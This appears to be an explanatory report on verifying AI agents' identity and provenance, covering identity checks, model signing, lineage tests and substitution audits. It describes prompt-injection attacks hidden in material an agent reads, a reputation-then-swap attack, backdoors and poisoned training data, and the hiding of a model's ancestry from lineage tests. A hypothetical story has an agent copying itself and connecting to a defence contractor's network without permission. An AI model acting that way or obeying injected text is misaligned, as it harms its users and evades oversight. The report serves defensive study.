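To test what identity checks contribute, Nguyen and Husain simulated a group of universities whose offices used AI agents. They ran 14 kinds of attack on five language models, with five wordings of each attack and three runs of each wording. In one attack, an outsider without credentials asked an agent for a student's grades.

With no defence, the system stopped this outsider 20% of the time, and only because the model happened to refuse. Once the system required an identity, it stopped the outsider every time. All the protections together, including limits on what agents could do with their tools, raised the share of all attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before, and the checks added less than a millisecond per request.

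The perfect score is unsurprising, because the system rejects any request without a key before it reaches the model. The 20% figure is more informative, since it suggests that operators should not rely on a model to turn strangers away. But most of the models were small and fairly old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and some of the runs may have contained empty replies. Five AI models judged the results, and four of them were also among the models tested.

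The simulation ran in a single process on one computer, and the attack tests involved only two of the eight simulated organisations. The simulation therefore cannot show how quickly real organisations would revoke a stolen key, or how carefully they would check applicants before issuing credentials. The attackers also followed fixed scenarios, whereas a real attacker who needed a key might steal one or trick an employee into handing it over.

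Attackers could also act through an agent that already has a valid identity. When Nguyen and Husain hid malicious instructions in material an agent was reading, the system stopped the attack 51% of the time without protections and 52% with them.

### What counts as the same agent

Identity checks require one lasting thing to identify. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to find one, using a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and recruits agents built on other companies' models, and at some point the group connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. The investigation points to a version of the agent that nobody claims.

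Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that might matter to the law. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity identifies an AI actor that persists over time and has coherent goals, so that the law could give it incentives directly.

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create "A-corps", companies that humans own but AIs run. An A-corp could act only by using its digital certificate, so every action could be traced to its owners. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AIs in charge to share power only with AIs that have the same goals, since otherwise they could lose the money and computing power they need. They expect that A-corps with muddled goals would tend to go out of business. These predictions are about institutions that do not exist yet, and they assume that AIs will have stable goals and protect their resources. Operators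 today can use ordinary contracts and credentials to get much of the benefit of tracing an agent's actions to its owners.

The operator still has to decide whether a track record applies to the agent it is dealing with. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identities of a model, a configured agent, a running program and a delegated authority. A single name cannot identify all four, so it makes sense to use several.

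Copies of an agent with the same model, software, instructions, tools and memory can share a track record, because they should behave alike. Each copy still needs its own identifier in the log so the company can tell which one sent a bad order. If their memories start to differ in ways that affect the work, each copy should have its own track record.

Sub-agents, which an agent creates to do part of its job, may exist for only a few minutes. Bengio and colleagues note that permanent credentials are impractical for sub-agents and that they need temporary ones. The results of the whole job can count towards the main agent's track record, as long as it keeps using the same kinds of sub-agents. Those results are weaker evidence of how a sub-agent would perform on its own.

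After a model update, the agent can keep its name because the same organisation is still responsible for it, but the operator should start a new track record. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that somebody could register a valid agent, build a good reputation and then secretly switch to a malicious model. Bengio and colleagues recommend that model developers announce significant changes and that organisations using the agent then verify it again.

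New instructions deserve the same treatment. Adding a sentence that tells the dispatch agent to prefer one carrier could affect its bookings more than a new model would. The company can record a hash of the instructions, a short code computed from the text that changes when the text is edited.

So the name that establishes responsibility should identify the deployed agent and its operator, while the track record should be tied to a particular version. Results from an earlier version are still some evidence about the current one, especially if the change was small. Unless the old firm recorded its updates, the freight company cannot tell how many of the 400 clean bookings the present version made.

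### Two airlines

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines barred customers' AI agents from booking or changing tickets. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, an agent needs United's written permission to use its website, even if a customer has willingly shared a password. The ban applies even when a person approves every step the agent takes, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*.

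CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United was worried about exposed personal information and unintended purchases. Better credentials could help with both. United also objected that passengers must personally confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing prohibited, and better credentials would not help with that.

United also has commercial objections. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he did not want "another middleman" between the airline and its customers, and an analyst told CBS News that searches by agents cost airlines money. Even perfect proof that Sarah had authorised her agent would not remove these objections, so a business may not want to deal with an agent even after confirming who it is and whom it acts for.

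Delta Air Lines lets agents make bookings through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for them. In an interview quoted by Shaikh in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, Bastian, Delta's chief executive, said the airline knows who the customer is but not who the customer's agent is.

Delta doesn't need to know much about the agent because the customer has agreed to bear the risk. But this doesn't solve Sarah's problem. The login shows whose account the agent is using, but not whether she wanted this particular booking.

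It is too early to say which policy works better, because few people use agents this way. Bastian called the volumes "quite modest". Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that agents placed only 500 Uber Eats orders and booked four rides in a week when Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries. United has not explained how it will detect agents that book through other companies. If it cannot detect them, the ban may mainly encourage agents to pose as their customers.

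The freight company could use both approaches. It could let a customer's agent check delivery times through the customer's account, since a mistake there would do little harm, but require a specific signed authorisation before redirecting a load.

### The privacy objection

An agent that presents the same key everywhere is easy to track. As the speakers at Indicio's webinar pointed out, businesses could compare records and work out where Sarah and her husband travel. A central register of agents would not solve this, because the company running it could see every booking it was asked to verify. Similarly, if the dispatch agent used one key for all its enquiries, carriers could find out which of their competitors it had also asked for a price.

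Indicio proposes that an agent reveal only the information a task requires and use a separate connection with each business, so that businesses cannot link its activities. The customer could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Indicio sells this kind of system, so its account is not independent, but Nguyen and Husain also recognise the privacy problem. They acknowledge, without offering a solution, that the certificates and logs in their own system could reveal which organisations deal with each other.

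If separate connections keep businesses from knowing that they are dealing with the same agent, those businesses cannot warn each other about it. An agent that cheats one carrier can then approach the next with a clean record. An issuer that knew all of the agent's identifiers could revoke them together, but it would then hold the information that the separate connections were meant to hide.

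## Provenance records and chain of title

From a valid credential, the freight company can learn who is responsible for an agent today, but not who trained the model, who changed it afterwards or whether the seller had the right to sell it. Buyers of land have had to answer similar questions about a property's history for centuries, and their method is a useful starting point.

### Chain of title in property law

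A chain of title is the series of documented transfers through which the present owner acquired a property. The buyer's lawyer starts from a root, an early document that everyone accepts as good evidence of ownership, such as a deed of sale. In England and Wales, the root for land outside the public register must normally be at least 15 years old. The lawyer then checks that whoever received the land in one deed passed it on in the next.

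If a deed is missing, an heir or an unpaid former owner may still have a claim. The lawyer also looks for encumbrances, which are other people's rights over the property, such as a mortgage or a neighbour's right of way. These usually survive a sale, so the buyer of a field may still have to let the neighbour cross it.

The underlying rule is that nobody can pass on a right they don't have. If a thief sells a bicycle to a shop and the shop sells it to a student, the student must normally return it to the owner, even though she paid a fair price and has a genuine receipt. The law makes some exceptions for honest buyers, and long possession can eventually cure a defect in the title to land.

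### Title, custody and lineage

The same rule applies to the parts of an agent, although people copy software instead of handing it over, and mostly license it rather than transfer ownership. Someone who posts a stolen model online can give thousands of people a working copy but can't give them permission to use it.

An agent's operator also needs facts that a land deed leaves out, because software is easy to alter and people constantly build new models out of old ones. It helps to keep three records:

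- Title: who may use each part, and on what terms.
- Custody: who was able to alter each part, and when.
- Lineage: which earlier model or code each part came from.

A contractor with an administrator's password has custody of an agent but no title to it. A firm may have bought its agent honestly and kept it secure, but built it on a model whose licence forbids commercial use. A licensed agent from a well-known laboratory may have spent six months on a server that a dismissed employee could access.

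### What a usable record contains

A record that covers title, custody and lineage would include:

- cryptographic hashes of the weights and the code
- the base model, its version and every later fine-tune (further training on new examples)
- the sources of the training data
- the licence for each part
- the instructions, with their earlier versions
- the tools the agent can use and the accounts they connect to
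- the contents of its memory and where the entries came from
- evaluation results, with the version that the evaluators tested
- every transfer, with the date, the parties and their signatures

An operator can fill in some of these entries itself. The freight company can hash the files, copy the instructions and list the tools on the first afternoon. But it can't reconstruct the training data or find out who had access to the server two years ago unless somebody recorded that information at the time.

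### Hashing and signing a model

The company can hash a model the same way as the agent's instructions. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one weight produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that uses hashes to sign whole models. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends the tool's format, and its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the signing procedure.

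1. The producer computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration.
2. The software lists the files and hashes in a manifest, in a standard form.
3. The producer signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the signature as a separate file.
4. The recipient decides whether it accepts this signer, then checks the signature.
5. The recipient hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the manifest. A single difference makes the check fail.

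CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Recipients should check the signature again just before loading the model, since somebody could swap a file after the download.

Producers can limit the damage from a stolen key by using short-lived certificates from Sigstore, a signing service that records each signature in a public log. According to *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, a producer that watches this log can notice signatures it did not make.

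CoSAI treats a signature as a claim by an identified party. The claim may be that the files are the ones the producer released, that a certain process made them, or that the model achieved a certain test score. Because the signature identifies the signer, a recipient who finds that a claim is false knows whom to distrust.

Fine-tuning a model changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches, and whoever made the change has to sign the new version. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that this has to be repeated after every modification, and that current methods become slow for the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte. If everyone who modified a model signed their version, and each signature referred to the previous version, the signatures would form a chain of lineage.

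### The signed file and the file people run

Many users of open models run a quantized copy instead of the files the developer released. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy. They can sign it, but the signature shows only who published it, not that it is faithful to the original.

An outsider could check this by repeating the compression and comparing the hashes, if the publisher recorded enough to repeat it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression.

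This result is less bad than it sounds, partly because GGUF has no field for the computer and software used for compression, so a publisher would have had to list them in the accompanying description. Files can also sometimes be reproduced when records are missing. Liu and Tsai worked out two settings missing from the descriptions of four of the repositories, then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Volunteers have done the same for ordinary software, and outsiders can now rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, with identical results.

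However, an exact match would show only that nobody tampered with the model during compression. If the developer's original was malicious, a faithful copy will be too.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions, suppliers and licences. Companies use these lists to see whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets.

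The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX is an international standard that began with software licences, and its newer AI profiles can describe how models and datasets relate to each other. A bill for the dispatch agent could therefore link its fine-tuned model to the base model and the fine-tuning data. CycloneDX lists a model as a component, along with its licence, external links and details from its model card, the descriptive page that developers publish with a model.

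Neither format includes a check that its entries are true, and much of the information comes from model cards. Otsuka and colleagues call a model card a disclosure rather than a credential, because nothing in it proves that a running model is the one described.

### How common these records are

Some large publishers now sign their models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking those signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. A tampered file will load if the company hasn't set up the check.

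Most AI bills of materials would have gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. Their average completeness score was 54 out of 100. About 73% of the bills included a licence, 39% named a dataset and 17% mentioned technical limitations. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful.

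The researchers made these bills themselves, so the figures measure what publishers put on their pages, not how many publishers supply a bill. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe, so it may also have missed other information.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the gap in training data records is real. The researchers examined 152,246 models, nearly all of which had at least one "like" from a user. They could connect only 39,942, about one in four, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for a model's ancestors. Practice is even less settled for whole agents, and Bengio and colleagues describe agentic supply chains as an area of ongoing research.

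### The dispatch agent's chain

The freight company can draw up the chain for its inherited agent by writing down each step and the evidence it has.

| Step | What the company has | What is missing | What the gap permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases the base model | A document with the model's name | Version, licence, hash | The licence may forbid commercial use |
| The old firm obtains the model | Nothing | Where the file came from | It may be a stranger's altered copy |
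| The old firm adapts it | Nothing | Any fine-tune and the data used | A fine-tune may favour one carrier or contain a customer's secrets |
| The old firm sets it up | Current instructions and memory | Earlier versions and their authors | A false entry may still affect payments |
| The old firm connects its accounts | A list of tools | Who holds the passwords and keys | The seller may still be able to pay or book in the agent's name |
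| The old firm sells the business | A signed contract | A list of parts, and consent from licensors | A supplier may end a licence or cut off a tool |

The sale is the best documented step, but the old firm could sell only the rights it had. If the base model was never licensed for commercial use, the sale contract cannot fix that, though it may let the company claim money from the seller if the seller can still pay. If the company bought the old firm's shares, the old firm still exists and generally keeps its licences, but if it bought only the assets, it may need each licensor's consent.

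The company can test several gaps at once by hashing the weight file and comparing the result with the hashes published by the base model's developer. If they match, the file is the developer's own release and nobody has fine-tuned it, so only the licence remains to check. If they do not match, the file could be a quantized copy, another version, a fine-tune or a file altered by an intruder. Even a tiny change produces an unrelated hash, so the company would have to compare the models themselves to find out which.

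### How a defect reaches a later holder

A later holder can lose the whole asset because of a fault at the start of the chain. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

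The FTC obtained a similar order in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent. They had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further, requiring it to delete face images and the models built on them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

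FTC orders usually bind a company's successors, so a buyer generally takes over the duty to delete. If an order covers everything developed with the data, a fine-tuned version of the model would probably have to be deleted too. It is less clear what would happen to an unrelated business that had downloaded the model in good faith, since the orders were against the companies that collected the data. But a business using the model through the supplier's online service would lose access when the supplier deleted it, however many bookings the agent had made without error.

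Licence defects can also pass down the chain less noticeably. Permissive licences let people use and modify a model, but require anyone who redistributes it to include the licence text and preserve the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% had kept the notice.

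They argue that such reuse may fall outside the licence, so that ordinary copyright applies and the user has no permission. That probably overstates the danger for most operators. A publisher who labels a model as free to use would have trouble suing people for relying on the label, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Operators can also easily ask for the missing text. An operator has more reason to worry about a model with no licence label, or one whose label conflicts with the licence of the model it came from.

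### Forged certificates for aircraft parts

Aviation has much stricter record-keeping than AI, but forged records still got through. When an approved manufacturer or repairer releases an engine part, its inspector issues a certificate declaring the part airworthy. Jose Zamora, the director of the British parts broker AOG Technics, sold 60,234 parts with false certificates between 2019 and 2023. The judge described how he did it in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026).

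Zamora started with copies of about 140 real certificates, which a technician at the Portuguese airline TAP had emailed him. He changed some of the details and sent them out with parts of unknown origin. Later he made his own certificates with help from a graphic designer. He sometimes used one certificate for several sales. He also forged shipping records and invented staff, including a quality director called David Stevens.

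TAP itself later became a customer. In June 2023, while discussing some engine dampers with the manufacturer, it mentioned that it had also bought some from AOG. The manufacturer looked at the certificate and replied that the supposed signer did not work there. When TAP contacted AOG, "David Stevens" promised an internal investigation and asked for the parts back. The useful check was to ask the issuer named on the certificate rather than the seller, and it happened almost by accident, more than a year after TAP's first purchase.

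Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading, and on 23 February 2026 the court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* reports losses of more than £39.3 million. The parts had sold for about £6.9 million.

Zamora said he had believed the parts were airworthy. Picken replied that nobody could know that without genuine documents. Many of the bolts and washers may have been good, but the airlines grounded aircraft and replaced the parts because they could not tell the good ones from the bad.

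Cryptographic signatures would have prevented much of this fraud, because altering a signed certificate invalidates it. A model's signature is also valid only for files with the listed hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different model, whereas a washer has no hash to tie it to its certificate. But many documents that accompany AI products, such as audit summaries and tables of test scores, are unsigned files that are as easy to edit as Zamora's.

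A model with genuine provenance records can also be bad. A developer may honestly sign a model without knowing that somebody planted harmful examples in its training data, and the signature would still be valid and every hash would match.

### Thompson's compiler

In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson explained how an untrusted tool can compromise a program even when the program's source code is clean. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a program that a computer can run. The compiler is itself a program, so people produce each new version by compiling its source code with an older one.

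Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first made it compile the Unix login program with a back door that would accept a secret password. The second made it insert both additions into any new compiler it compiled. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code, because the compromised compiler would keep putting them back. An inspector could read all the source code for both programs and find nothing wrong.

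With a language model, the training data and training code are roughly the source code, and the weights are the compiled program. Checking that they match is harder for the operator than for Thompson's inspector, who could at least use a second, independent compiler and compare the results. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model, and different hardware or random choices could produce different weights anyway.

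Pranav V and colleagues extend the argument to groups of agents. If one agent designs a program and another writes the code, a developer who reviews only the code also relies on the first agent's design. So if the old firm's engineers used a coding agent to build the dispatch agent, the coding agent also belongs in the dispatch agent's lineage.

Thompson showed that inspecting a program's source code cannot rule out tampering, because the compiler may have inserted malicious code. This doesn't mean that most programs are compromised, since an attacker would need access to the compiler. A good custody record reduces the number of people who could have had that access, so it is valuable even when nobody can inspect the compiled program.

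### Whether origin matters more than conduct

Tracing an agent's origin is arguably mostly a waste of effort. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and an operator that reaches a model through an online service can't hash its weights. Every tool also depends on earlier tools, so the search has no natural end. However, the operator can record everything the agent does from the first day, and harms such as lost goods and misdirected payments come from those actions.

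The record of an agent's actions covers only what has already happened. The 400 clean bookings would not reveal a deletion order against the base model's developer, a password that the seller has not used yet, or a behaviour that an earlier holder hid and that appears only under rare conditions. Investigating the agent's origin can uncover such risks before they do damage.

That justifies investigating the agent's history, but not insisting on a complete one. The most useful links in the freight company's chain are also the easiest to check. Within a few days, the company can look up the licence, compare the hashes, replace the credentials and read the sale contract. The original training data will probably remain unknown, as it does for nearly everyone who uses a language model. To manage that risk, the company has to rely on limits on what the agent can do and records of what it does.

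If the company cannot repair a link in the chain of title, it may be able to replace the part of the agent that the link covers. It could download the base model again from the developer, check the signature and write new instructions, which would give the agent a new root of title. The airlines did much the same with their engines, at far greater expense. However, the agent would have to start a new track record, so the company would know where it came from but have little evidence of how well it works.

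## Testing a claimed origin when the records are missing or doubtful

If the hash of the dispatch agent's weight file doesn't match any hash the base model's developer has published, the freight company can still investigate the file's origin by comparing how the agent's model and the base model behave.

A lineage test checks whether one model descends from another, while a substitution audit checks whether an online service is running the model it advertises. The freight company needs a lineage test because it has the agent's model on its own machines. If the model ran on a provider's servers, the company would need a substitution audit.

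### How a lineage test works

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a descendant keeps much of its ancestor's behavior. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this similarity to test whether one model descends from another. The test requires only sending prompts to the models and reading the replies, so the company could apply it.

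1. Choose many short, random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it in the same way.
2. Send the prompts to the agent's model and to the named base model, and record the first token (a word or part of a word) that each produces. Count how often the two agree.
3. Send the same prompts to several control models, which do similar work to the base model but are not ancestors of the agent's model. Their agreement with the agent's model shows how much agreement to expect by coincidence.
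4. For each control, run a z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions. It gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the base model were really no closer to the agent's model than that control.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons, since a test with many controls has many chances to go wrong. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05 divided by 10, the next no more than 0.05 divided by 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Conclude that the model is a descendant only if all ten pass.

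Suppose the agent's model agrees with the named base on 580 of 1,000 prompts, and with each of the ten controls on between 310 and 430. The gap between the base and the closest control is 150 prompts. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion times, so the company could conclude that the base model is the ancestor. If the closest control had agreed on 560 prompts, the gap would be only 20. A gap that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so the test would be inconclusive.

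Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the derivations it reported were real (precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones (recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because a more sensitive test also picks up faint similarities between unrelated models. These figures are for searches across all possible parents. When the researchers started with one suspected parent, as the freight company can, precision was close to 100%.

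Poorly chosen controls can make the test unreliable. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. Two medical models may agree often just because both specialise in medicine, so a specialised model needs controls from the same field.

### Newer fingerprints

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs or internals that survives modification and so indicates lineage. One example is the agreement on next tokens. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use shared mistakes instead. They named their method after the study of how manuscripts descend from one another, in which scholars look for inherited variants.

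Stemma starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the possible ancestor answers wrongly but confidently, whatever the order of the options. It favours mistakes that an unrelated model does not share. In one example, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model on 39 of the 40 questions. Another model from the same developer that did not descend from that base matched it on only 10.

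In a test on 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, was 0.967. Guessing would give 0.5.

The results of these tests depend heavily on the tester's access. Zhang and colleagues also ran the test by Nikolić and colleagues. Its AUC was only 0.556 when some models received plain text and others received chat-formatted messages, but it rose to 0.988, slightly ahead of Stemma's 0.965, when every model received plain text. Customers of an online service often cannot choose the format, and an agent that answers only freight enquiries may refuse a multiple-choice quiz.

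*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) requires more access because it compares lists of likely next tokens rather than single answers. The method gives each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and lists the 20 next tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the prompts. Using the models' final outputs, the method distinguished same-lineage pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.90. With only the top five tokens, the AUC was 0.87.

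Finding the exact parent was harder. Wu and colleagues tested five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The documented base ranked first among 33 candidates for one model and second for the other four. In two of those four cases, the instruction-tuned version of the same base ranked first, once by 0.58 to 0.57.

Models can also be highly similar without one descending from the other. The Pythia research models, which learned from identical data but share no weights, had an average similarity of 0.48. The average was 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.22 between models with no documented relationship. The first two averages cover only three pairs each, but models that other organisations had trained on the same collection of text showed the same effect. A lineage test could therefore mistake two models trained on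 the same data for a base model and its descendant.

### Why a set can be more honest than one name

A test that always picks the closest candidate will pick one even if the true ancestor is not on the list. When Wu and colleagues removed the documented base models from their list, another relative came first in all five cases. When they also removed the close relatives, the top candidate led by less than 1% in four of the five. A near tie may suggest that the ancestor is missing, but nobody has yet checked a cut-off on a separate group of models.

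Checking a model against a long list of possible ancestors also produces false matches. Suppose the freight company had no document and compared its model with 100 possible ancestors, one of them real. At Stemma's error rates, the company would have an 88% chance of finding the real one and should expect about one false match among the other 99. Any given match would be slightly more likely to be false than true.

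A model can also have more than one ancestor. If the old firm fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of a base model, both earlier models are ancestors, and a test that identifies only one leaves out part of the history.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, describe a procedure that returns a set of possible source models. It first measures how far each candidate is from the model in question. To check whether the closest one stands out, it repeatedly shuffles the distances among the candidates and counts how often chance produces a candidate that close. If that happens rarely enough, the procedure adds the closest candidate to the set and repeats the check on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out, so the set can be empty.

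In trials with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. The researchers also prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the probability that the set includes every true ancestor among the candidates reaches at least a level the user chooses, such as 95%.

This guarantee does not cover an ancestor that is missing from the list, and comparing behaviour cannot identify an ancestor that behaves no more like the model than an unrelated model does. The default of 100,000 prompts may also be too expensive on an online service that charges by use. The trials covered only models with up to 3 billion weights, and the largest modern models have far more.

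For the freight company, a set of two possible models may be as useful as a single name. If both models' licences allow commercial use, the company doesn't need to know which one the old firm started from. If one licence forbids it, the company knows it has a problem to investigate, which a single best match might have hidden.

### Auditing an online model service

Providers can save money by serving a smaller or compressed model under the advertised name, and the customer sees only the replies. Checking the provider's keys won't reveal the change, as Nguyen and Husain found when they replaced models in their simulation.

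Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an audit that customers can run themselves. The customer sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Models choose words partly at random, so even two batches of replies from one model will differ. The audit therefore compares the differences between the two batches with the differences inside each batch:

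distance = (similarity within batch A) + (similarity within batch B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

Similarity here is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. If both batches come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The customer can estimate how large a distance chance could produce by mixing the two batches, splitting the mixture at random into two many times, and calculating the distance each time.

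In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the median chance of detecting an altered model was 77.4%. The alterations included compression and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical mark in the text. The audit detected a swap to a different model every time, except between closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

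A provider can fail an audit without swapping the model if it has compressed or fine-tuned the model, added a watermark or applied the settings incorrectly. A customer could run a lineage test on the same service to help tell an altered version of the advertised model from an unrelated one. The figures are two years old, so they are poor evidence of what the companies serve today. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies and among those whose services all passed. But the researchers say they did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

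Later methods use other signals. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the claimed model. The test uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the service's choice of token among the alternatives. If the two models are the same, the ranks should follow a predictable distribution. The test doesn't need the service's own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues mention a May 2026 method that tests how stable a service's answers are near the limits of its model's knowledge.

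All these audits need something to compare the service with. Customers can download an open model for this. They can't download a closed one, but they can save a batch of replies on the first day and compare later batches with it. That would reveal a change in the service, but not whether it ran the right model to begin with.

### Signed evidence of what ran

Statistical tests infer the model from its behaviour, whereas hardware attestation provides signed evidence of what a computer is running. The program runs in an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the computer's owner cannot normally read or alter. The hardware records a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. If the program also checks the hash of the weight file before loading it, an outsider can establish which model is running.

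Attestation works best when the agent's host (whoever controls the computer the agent runs on) also runs the model. But most agents get their model from an outside service, which would have to set up attestation on its own servers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get signed evidence without the service's help, but both cover the messages rather than the model.

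| Method | What the signature covers | Who signs | What the operator must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave running the model | The program in the enclave | The processor | The manufacturer and the enclave's security |
| Enclave relaying messages | Messages to and from an online service | The enclave | The manufacturer, the enclave's security and the service |
| Web Proof | A fixed record of an encrypted web session | A notary | The notary and the service |

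A Web Proof prevents an agent's host from inventing or editing a reply. It uses the encryption that already protects web traffic. The host and an independent notary set up the connection together, so neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation without being able to read it. The host can then show chosen parts of the conversation to someone else, who checks them against the notary's signature.

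A Web Proof shows that a reply came from a particular service, but not which model the service used. The proof will still be valid if the service swaps its model, so the customer would need a substitution audit to catch the swap.

An agent's work usually involves many such exchanges. Grigor and colleagues call the sequence of its outputs and tool calls an execution trace, which is verifiable when every step has a proof. A separate document lists the agent's model and tools and how to check each one. The document's hash is the agent's identifier, so changing the declared configuration changes the identifier.

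The researchers built a trading agent to try this. It used an enclave to relay public market prices and Web Proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. It took an average of 5.8 seconds per authenticated decision. In their other measurements, a Web Proof typically made the first message of a conversation 15 to 80% slower. By the 32nd message, each exchange took about two to eight times as long as it would have without a proof. A freight company could tolerate that delay when approving a large payment, but probably not for every routine enquiry.

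With purely mathematical proofs of a model's calculations, operators would not have to rely on a manufacturer or notary, but these proofs take far too long to produce for large models. Grigor and colleagues cite a proof time of about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 weights, about a millionth the size of a modern language model.

A host can still cheat by withholding decisions it dislikes or presenting an old proof as new. Anyone who steals the notary's signing key can forge proofs. Attestation also depends on the security of hardware enclaves, from which researchers have sometimes extracted secret keys.

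### Heavy modification and concealment

Lineage tests work only while a descendant still resembles its ancestor. Compression usually reduces the resemblance only slightly. Wu and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.92 between a model and a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight, and 0.82 to 0.85 for copies compressed to 4 bits. Extensive retraining or changes to the model's structure can weaken the resemblance until a test can't detect it. Nikolić and colleagues argue that this is uncommon because retraining on that scale costs nearly as much as building a model from scratch.

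A seller may also want to hide a model's origin, perhaps because the seller has broken the original licence. Stemma and the test by Nikolić and colleagues both assume that nobody has altered the model to avoid detection, and their published accuracy figures depend on that assumption. If the seller has a motive to hide the origin, finding no match is weak evidence that the model is original. A match is still informative, because hiding a model's ancestry normally means making it look less like its ancestor.

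Unlike most testers, the freight company has the weight file. Wu and colleagues cite methods that compare weights directly and can reconstruct a family tree of fine-tuned models. If the base model's weights are public, the company should use such a comparison alongside the behavioural tests.

### What a match gives the operator

If the dispatch agent's model matches the base model in the document, the company can look up that model's licence, its published security flaws and any legal orders against its developer. The company should assume that its own copy has these flaws until it has tested for them.

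Lineage tests are useful because fine-tuning barely affects their results, but for the same reason a match provides no assurance about what later training did. If the old firm had trained the model to favour one carrier, the model would probably still complete sentences about Bhutan as its ancestor does, and the match could be just as strong.

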